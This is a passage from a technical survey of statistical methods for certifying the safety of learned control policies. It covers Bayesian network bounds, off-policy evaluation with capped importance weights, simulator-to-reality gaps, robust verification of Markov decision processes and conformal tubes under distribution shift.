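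| Obstacles | Policy | Successful simulated runs | Average lower bound | Cells with a bound above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 63.9% |
| One | Maximizes bound | 0.94 | 0.789 | 80.8% |
| Three | Learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 48.4% |
| Three | Maximizes bound | 0.94 | 0.597 | 62.4% |
| Five triangles | Learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 19.3% |
| Five triangles | Maximizes bound | 1.00 | 0.710 | 91.0% |

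Each bound is an average over the whole state space, but the plotted runs of the learned policies all start from the task's initial state, so the gap between the two columns of probabilities does not measure how loose the bounds are.

Some of these averages seem too high for the method as described. The noise margin covers 99% of the noise in each coordinate, so with four coordinates every step should multiply the bound by 0.99⁴ = 0.961. No cell outside the goal can have a higher bound than that, and a cell ten steps away cannot exceed 0.67. Goal cells have a bound of 1, but with one obstacle they make up at most 21.2% of all cells, since otherwise the learned policy's average would be higher than 0.212. Even if every other certified cell reached 0.961, the second row could average only 0.785, and the paper reports 0.789. The software probably left the factor out, as the printed algorithm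 for choosing a policy does. With a margin of 3.9 standard deviations instead of 2.6, the factor would lower the bound by only about 2% over 50 steps.

The 2021 paper compares the bound with simulation more directly, averaging it only over cells where simulated runs start. These cells are near the goal, and each simulated figure comes from 100 runs. For learned policies, the bound was 0.44 against a simulated 0.74 for the puck, 0.79 against 1.00 for a car with three coordinates, and 0.67 against 1.00 for a hovercraft. For policies chosen to raise the bound, it was 0.96, 0.86 and 0.97, respectively. The dynamics models again had a single hidden layer, with 64 units.

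These runs simulated the Bayesian network. They show how much is lost by using weight boxes and cells, but not whether the model is correct. The 2024 paper is less clear about what was simulated, since it describes its simulations as runs of the network in one place and of the real environment in another.

The method works less well on larger problems. With layers of 12 units, the average bound fell from 0.811 for one layer to 0.621 for three. Drawing more networks raised the three-layer bound to 0.867 but took one and a half times as much computing time, so the drop came from the calculation and not from a more dangerous policy. For a robot car with more than 20 coordinates, Wicker and colleagues certified only a single step, because a longer horizon would have needed far too many cells.

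### What a prior can add

Engineers usually know something about a machine before they test it. They may have built earlier versions or know the physics that governs it, but a method that must work for every possible system ignores this knowledge. Suppose that a new robot completes five runs safely. The exact binomial lower bound on its safety probability is 0.55 at 95% confidence. If the engineers' experience of similar robots is equivalent to 100 earlier runs with two failures, the posterior after the same five runs puts the safety probability above 0.955 with probability 0.95.

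The posterior also gives the probability that the particular system being certified is unsafe, given the data the engineers have, which a PAC guarantee does not. This probability does not change if the engineers stopped testing because the results looked good, and they can use the same data to train a policy and to judge it. Counting safe runs requires a correction in both cases. These advantages weaken when the posterior is approximate, because a search for the policy with the best bound will favour policies that benefit from errors in the approximation.

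Physical knowledge can be built into the prior. Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, study machines for which engineers know how energy flows between the parts and where friction removes it, but must learn from data how much energy each state stores. They hold this energy function fixed and allow separate error probabilities for the safe set and for the motion. If each is 0.025, the system stays safe with posterior probability at least 0.95, and this bound does not shrink with every step. Their controller corrects unsafe actions as it runs, so the guarantee covers the corrected policy. They tested it with a Gaussian process on a simulated mass on a spring, but any learning method works if its posterior is well calibrated.

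### When the posterior is confident and wrong

A posterior bound with probability 0.95 is correct 95% of the time on average over systems drawn from the prior, but this guarantees nothing about any particular system. Suppose the new robot's true safety probability is 0.90 because its gripper differs from the earlier ones. With the prior worth 100 runs, the 95% posterior bound after five new runs exceeds 0.90, and is therefore wrong, unless all five fail, which happens once in 100,000 tests. The binomial bound of 0.55 is much lower than the posterior bound of 0.955, but binomial bounds are correct at least 95% of the time for this robot and for any other.

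More data would eventually outweigh that prior, but they cannot correct a model that is unable to represent the true dynamics. Suppose that engineers record 20 runs of ten steps from x = 0 and fit x' = θx + v, where v is normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. The true θ is 1/2, but each step also has a 1 in 500 chance of a gust that throws the system out of the safe set [−1, 1]. The chance that the 200 recorded steps contain no gust is about two in three. If they contain none, the posterior puts the risk over ten steps far below one in a million, when the true risk is about 2%. Even a million transitions, with 2,000 gusts among them, would only make the engineers surer of θ, because no value of θ produces gusts. Counting the 20 safe runs, without fitting a model, gives a lower bound of 0.861 on the safety probability, which is correct.

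A neural network can represent far more than a single θ, but the models of Wicker and colleagues also assume Gaussian noise of constant size. Their prior on the weights uses no knowledge of the vehicle. They set its variance to twice the value given by a standard rule for initializing networks because that choice had performed well in earlier work.

Approximate inference adds a further error. On the layout with one obstacle, variational inference, the cruder approximation, gave the learned policy a more reassuring average bound than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did (0.399 compared with 0.212). The two policies differed somewhat, but the variational posterior also showed five to ten times less uncertainty about the dynamics. Wicker and colleagues attribute the higher bound to this lower uncertainty, and cite earlier findings that variational inference understates uncertainty. They had already warned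 in 2021 that a flawed posterior can make the stated safety probability differ from the true one, and found that the uncertainty of their networks for two simulated robots might not be well calibrated.

Fresh runs of the real system can reveal a bad posterior. If the posterior predicts a safety probability of 0.99 and 5 of 100 runs fail, the engineers should distrust it, because a system that safe would have five or more failures in fewer than 1 in 200 such tests. They can also use the Bayesian network only to predict the path at the centre of a conformal tube, whose average coverage holds even if the posterior is wrong.

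## When the data come from another policy, a simulator or a changing system

All the methods so far assume that the data come from the machine that engineers will deploy, running under deployment conditions. Some also need complete runs of the finished policy.

Engineers often have no data from the real system running the policy they want to verify under unchanging dynamics. They may instead have years of records from an older controller, a million runs of a simulator, or tests of a machine whose behaviour changes from day to day. Neither a high confidence level nor more data of the same kind protects against the error this mismatch can cause, just as neither protects against a wrong Lipschitz constant.

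### Runs recorded under another policy

Some policies are too risky to try without evidence that they work. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives automatic dosing of the anaesthetic propofol as one example of an application hindered by this problem. Off-policy evaluation estimates how such a policy (the target policy) would perform, using data recorded while a different policy (the behaviour policy) controlled the same system.

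Suppose that in state x the behaviour policy picks action a with probability b(a | x) and the target policy picks it with probability π(a | x). Each recorded run gets an importance weight, as in the simulation of rare failures. Here the weight is the product over all the run's steps of

π(a | x) / b(a | x).

The transition probabilities contribute the same factor to a run's probability under both policies, so they cancel in the run's weight and don't need to be known. The average weight over all runs, with the weights of unsafe runs set to zero, is an unbiased estimate of the target policy's safety probability.

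If the target policy is deterministic and chooses from a short list of actions, π is 1 for its chosen action and 0 for the rest. A single mismatch gives the whole run a weight of zero. A run that matches at every step stands in for all the runs that did not, so its weight grows exponentially with the horizon:

| Chance of a match at each step | Weight after 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
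|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1.1 quadrillion |

If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, about 98 of 100,000 ten-step runs match the target policy at every step, and probably none of 100,000 twenty-step runs do.

Thomas and colleagues wanted a lower bound with a stated confidence, which large weights make difficult. They tested 100,000 runs of 20 steps on a simplified mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Both policies were random, and results were scaled to lie between 0 and 1 before weighting. The weighted results averaged 0.191 and reached about 316, but they could have been as large as about 2.5 billion, because some action was nearly three times as likely under the target policy as under the policy that generated the data, and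 in principle it could occur at every step. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to that largest possible value, so the inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on a quantity that cannot be negative.

Their solution is to cap every weighted result at some value c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. If Y is the capped result, V its sample variance and n the number of runs, the bound is

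mean of Y − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

A low cap c greatly reduces the average, while a high one makes the last term large. Thomas and colleagues use one twentieth of the runs to choose c and the rest to compute the bound, because the proof requires a cap that does not depend on the data it is applied to. For the mountain car, the best cap was around 100 and the bound was 0.154.

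Engineers have to weight the safe runs, because capping the weights of the unsafe ones would hide part of the risk. They also have to weight the safe runs when the behaviour policy never takes some of the target policy's actions. In *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026), off-policy evaluation requires the behaviour policy to sometimes take every action the target policy might take. Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower bound stays valid without this condition, since the missing runs can only lower the average.

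The method needs a lot of data. In a marketing simulator trained on a large company's website records, Thomas and colleagues needed 2 million runs to show with 95% confidence that a new policy for choosing advertisements was better than the old one. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that needing this much data rules the method out for robotics. It instead uses bootstrapping, which resamples the recorded data to get tighter bounds, but these are approximate and may fail more often than their stated confidence level implies.

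For a deterministic policy with few actions, engineers can sometimes use far fewer recorded runs by counting only those that match the target policy's action at every step. Suppose the behaviour policy picks the target's action with probability 0.9 in every state, and the horizon is 50 steps. By a new calculation, certifying a safety probability of 0.99 with the capped bound would take about 14 million recorded runs, even if none failed. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of matching runs, which varies by chance and is multiplied by 194 in the estimate. Because the chance of a match is the same in every state, the matching runs are a fair sample of the target policy's own runs, and engineers can apply the exact binomial bound to them directly. That bound needs 299 matching runs, all safe, which should turn up among about 58,000 recorded runs. If the chance of a match differs between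 states, the matching runs over-represent states where the policies usually agree, and the engineers have to discard some of them at random to restore the balance.

Here the size of the shift is the ratio of two action probabilities. Engineers can calculate it if the behaviour policy b was a program that logged its own probabilities. If human doctors chose the doses, someone has to estimate b, and the bound is no longer sound. As a check, the weights should average about 1. A lower average suggests that the records lack some actions the target policy takes, or that runs with large weights are too rare to have appeared.

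No check on the records can rule out that the recorded decisions depended on unrecorded information. Suppose doctors gave less propofol to patients who looked frail, but nobody recorded frailty. Large doses would look safer than they are, because they went to more robust patients.

### Deterministic policies with continuous actions

If the action is a steering angle that the behaviour policy drew from a continuous distribution, the probability that it exactly equals the target policy's angle is zero, as *Policy Evaluation and Optimization with Continuous Treatments* (2018) points out. Every weight is then zero, and so is the lower bound on the safety probability.

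That paper's remedy is kernel smoothing, which also gives weight to actions close to the target's. If the recorded actions are spread evenly over [−1, 1] and any action within 0.1 of the target's counts as a match, one action in ten matches. After ten steps, a run that matches throughout has a weight of 10 billion. Widening the margin to 0.5 reduces this weight to 1,024, but the estimate then describes a policy that steers at random within half a unit of the intended angle. Such a policy might hit a wall that the real one avoids, or avoid one that the real one hits.

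The 2018 method covers a single decision. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* (2020) applies smoothing to several steps. In *Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies*, Lee, Guntara and colleagues (2024) use smoothing when updating an estimate of the policy's long-run value, and learn which differences between actions matter most. They derive the bias and variance that smoothing causes and choose the kernel that minimises the mean squared error. This makes the estimate more accurate on average but does not give a sound lower bound.

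A sound bound would have to limit how much a small change in the action can change the outcome, which is an assumption about the dynamics. Engineers willing to make such an assumption may do better with a model. An interval model with a Lipschitz constant for the action can use any recorded transition whose action is near the policy's. It combines transitions from different runs, so no single run has to match the policy's actions for fifty steps. As before, the engineers have to supply the constant and cannot confirm it from the data.

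### How far a simulator's error can move the answer

With a simulator, engineers can run the target policy itself as often as they like, but they need to know how much the simulator's safety probability can differ from the real one.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. For two coins that land heads with probability 0.50 and 0.51, the distance is 0.01. Let ε be the largest total variation distance, over all safe states, between the real closed-loop kernel and the simulator's.

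The backward recursion gives the failure probability from each state at each step, once with the real kernel and once with the simulator's. Let D(k) be the largest difference between the two at step k. At the horizon both use the same ones and zeros, so D(H) = 0. At an earlier step, the two averages can differ for two reasons:

- The failure probabilities at the next states differ, which contributes at most D(k + 1).
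- The probabilities of reaching those states differ. This contributes at most ε, because every failure probability lies between 0 and 1.

So D(k) is at most D(k + 1) + ε, and over H steps the safety probabilities differ by at most Hε. With ε = 0.001 and H = 50, the difference is at most 0.05, so a policy that is safe with probability 0.99 in the simulator is safe with probability at least 0.94 in reality.

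A slightly sharper bound is 1 − (1 − ε)^H, or 0.049 in this case. It cannot be improved in general, because the difference is exactly that large when the simulator never fails but a part of the real machine breaks with probability 0.001 at every step.

Most errors change the safety probability by much less than the bound allows. Suppose a simulator of the ten-step random walk uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 when the true value is 0.101. Then ε is about 0.005 and the bound allows a difference of 0.05, but the safety probability from the worst start changes by less than 0.001. The bound is loose because it has to cover the case where every discrepancy leads to a failure.

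Engineers also rarely know ε, and a small ε requires a very accurate simulator. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and the simulator misplaces the average next state by a distance d, then ε is about 0.4d/σ. For ε to be 0.001, the simulated average must therefore be within σ/400 of the true one. In a system without noise, any error makes ε equal to 1, because the real and simulated next states never coincide.

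Rare events are another difficulty. The real machine might do something with probability 0.001 that never happens in the simulator. To rule this out with 95% confidence, engineers need about 3,000 real transitions from a single state, and they would have to repeat this for every state. If the next state is continuous, no number of samples can show that two distributions are close in total variation unless one assumes they are smooth.

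*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds a simpler quantity, the distance between a model's predicted next state and the average next state of a stochastic system. The bound covers the whole state space, but it depends on a Lipschitz constant and on how densely the engineers sample. It also concerns only the average. If the average is off by 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, ε is 0.04, and the safety probability could differ by 0.4 over ten steps.

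In practice, then, someone has to assert a value of ε, which real transitions can refute but not confirm.

### Many simulated runs and a few real ones

Engineers can measure the gap's average effect on the outcome instead of assuming its size. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) do this with SureSim, described in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They recreate each real test in simulation, with the same object in the same position, and run many more tests in simulation only. If the policy averages 0.90 in simulation, and real scores average 0.05 lower than simulated ones in the paired tests, the estimate of its average real score is 0.85.

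The confidence interval around this estimate is valid for a finite number of tests and a sim-to-real gap of any size. It requires that scores have known bounds and that all test conditions come from one distribution, with a random subset chosen for real trials. More simulations narrow the interval until most of its width comes from uncertainty in the paired differences. A simulator can therefore be very inaccurate and still useful, and *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) notes that the ideal simulator for SureSim has the same error in every trial.

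Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a robot arm, scoring each trial between 0 and 1 to allow for partial success. The first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 further simulations, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. They estimated that adding simulations reduced the number of hardware trials needed by more than 25%. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 for this policy. For the second policy, a general-purpose robot model called π₀, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was about 20%. When they restricted π₀ to three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped.

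The stated confidence does not strictly apply to these robot tests. The real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulations used objects from a separate online library. Badithela and colleagues removed library objects that had no real counterpart, but that does not make the two distributions the same. They say no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

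SureSim bounds average performance but helps much less with rare failures. Suppose that 60 paired tests are all safe in both reality and simulation, and so are a million further simulations. The 60 real runs alone give an exact lower bound of 0.951 on the safety probability at 95% confidence. A robot that never fails in simulation but has a real safety probability slightly above 0.951 would produce these same results more than 5% of the time. No method with 95% confidence can therefore certify more than 0.951 from them without assuming something about the gap between simulation and reality.

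*Sim2Val* (2025) reports a much larger reduction in real-world testing for self-driving cars. It estimates how close the car comes to other objects, using 138 recordings of intersections paired with simulations and 781 further simulations. The estimate was as precise as one from 807 real recordings. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, perhaps because the simulator reconstructs scenes from the driving logs. A perfect simulator could have matched at most 919 real recordings, the total number of scenes.

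Badithela and colleagues object that this method estimates the variance from the same small sample and then treats the estimate as an upper limit, so its intervals may be too narrow. In their simulated comparison, its coverage seemed to get worse as they added simulations.

Other methods make different assumptions about the gap between simulation and reality. According to *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, a method by Vincent and colleagues assumes the gap goes in only one direction. Another method, X4Val, replaces the pairing with a learned predictor, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, concludes that existing methods do not provide a general confidence score for simulation results. It recommends using fresh pairs, including some near the pass mark, to test any claim that simulated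 and real verdicts agree.

Engineers can also use the simulator to find a policy and then verify it on real data. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) tests candidate policies with the bound of Thomas and colleagues. The certificate remains valid even if the simulator is poor, but the resulting candidates have a smaller safety margin in reality, so certifying them takes more test data.

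### Systems that differ from run to run

Even real runs of the policy being verified may have different dynamics. A drone flies in different weather each day, and a robot's joints may be stiffer in the morning. Counting safe runs still gives a valid estimate of the safety probability if deployment has the same random mix of conditions as the tests. That estimate is not enough if someone needs a guarantee for each run, or if future conditions may differ from the average of past ones.

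Mazumdar, Bujorianu and Wisniewski (2025), in *Data-Driven Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, study a system with finitely many states and a fixed policy. The transition probabilities may differ between runs, but from any given state, those of any two runs differ by at most r in total variation. (The paper uses a version of the Wasserstein distance that equals total variation.) For each state and time step, the data consist of N observed next states, each from a different run.

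The theorem combines this variation with the uncertainty from finite data:

- Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference between the observed frequencies and the average transition probabilities over all runs. It requires independent samples, but they need not have the same distribution. With m states, the total variation distance is at most ρ = (m/2) √(ln(2m/δ) / 2N), with confidence 1 − δ.
- Each run is within r of every other run, so it is also within r of their average.

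The transition probabilities of each run are therefore within r + ρ of the observed frequencies. A backward recursion then computes the worst case by moving r + ρ of probability from the safest destinations to the most dangerous one at every state and step. With confidence 1 − δ, the result is an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state before a goal state, for any transition probabilities within r of the average.

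The paper's example has ten ordinary states, two unsafe states and eight goal states. At each step before the tenth, the system moves to an unsafe state with probability 0.3, to a goal state with probability 0.3, and otherwise stays among the ordinary states. At the tenth step, it moves to an unsafe state or a goal state with equal probability. By symmetry, it fails with probability 0.5.

Now let r = 0.2. With one step left, the worst failure probability is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. With two steps left, it is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.78, and over ten steps it rises to 0.83. Allowing for finite data raises it to 0.93, even though Mazumdar and colleagues generated 100,000 samples for each state and action. The guaranteed probability of avoiding failure therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.17 and then to 0.07.

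The last figure needs a correction because the recursion uses estimates for ten states at ten steps, while the proof's confidence level covers only one state at one step. Dividing δ among all 100 state-step pairs raises the failure bound from 0.93 to 0.96. The formula for ρ is also looser than necessary, because it adds up a worst-case error for each of the 20 possible next states. Recalculating with McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds the total error directly, gives a failure bound of 0.86 and covers all 100 pairs. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from r.

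The user has to supply r and cannot test it with the data described in the theorem. Suppose half of all runs moved from some state to an unsafe one. Every run may have had a probability of 0.5 of doing so, in which case r could be 0. Or half the runs may have been certain to fail and the other half certain not to, in which case r is 1. With one observation per run, the records look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, engineers would have to return the system to the same state several times under the conditions of a single run.

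### Conformal tubes with an allowance for shift

Another approach is to bound the change in the distribution of whole trajectories. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh calibrate a conformal tube on simulated runs and assume that the distribution of real trajectories is within a distance τ of the simulated one. If the distance is total variation, the probability that a run leaves the tube can rise by at most τ. With τ = 0.15, a tube that contains 95% of simulated runs therefore contains at least 80% of real ones.

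To guarantee 80% in reality under a shift of τ = 0.15, engineers calibrate the tube at 95% in simulation, plus a small correction for the finite number of runs. They cannot guarantee 1 − τ or more, because that would require a tube that contains every possible run. If they know only the one-step error ε, they can take τ = Hε, where H is the number of steps. In the example with ε = 0.001 and 50 steps, this gives τ = 0.05.

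The experiments used simulated systems for both roles, with more noise in the "real" one. This table shows how many runs of the noisier system had errors within the calibrated radius:

| System | Allowed shift τ | Guaranteed | With allowance | Without allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, 100 steps | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter, 100 steps | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Unstable oscillator, 50 steps | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

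Without the allowance, the radius missed its target in all three tests. The quadcopter's complete tube still contained all 10,000 test runs, because the method also widens the tube to cover every starting state. The oscillator started from a tiny region, so its tube gained little extra width this way and contained only 56.5% of runs without the allowance.

The method also works with other distances, and the choice affects how quickly the guarantee weakens. With Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities, a limit of 0.05 means that 99% coverage in simulation guarantees at least 94.5% in reality, and 99.99% guarantees about 98.7%. Engineers can therefore bring the guarantee as close to 1 as they like by raising the coverage in simulation. But the assumption is much stronger, because the divergence is infinite if the real system can do anything that is impossible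 in the simulator.

The user also supplies τ here. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh say that users can estimate it from data, and they checked their own values with 300,000 trajectories. Engineers with that many real runs wouldn't need the allowance, because they could calibrate the tube on those runs directly. Even a few real runs can replace it. If 14 real runs all stay inside a tube fixed beforehand, the exact binomial bound gives 95% confidence that the tube contains at least 80% of real runs, whatever τ is.

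The allowance τ is more useful before any real run exists, or for changes that are still to come. For example, engineers cannot measure next year's wear on a motor from today's runs, so they still have to set τ by judgement. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* lists a related method by Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues that monitors a system under distribution shift while it runs.
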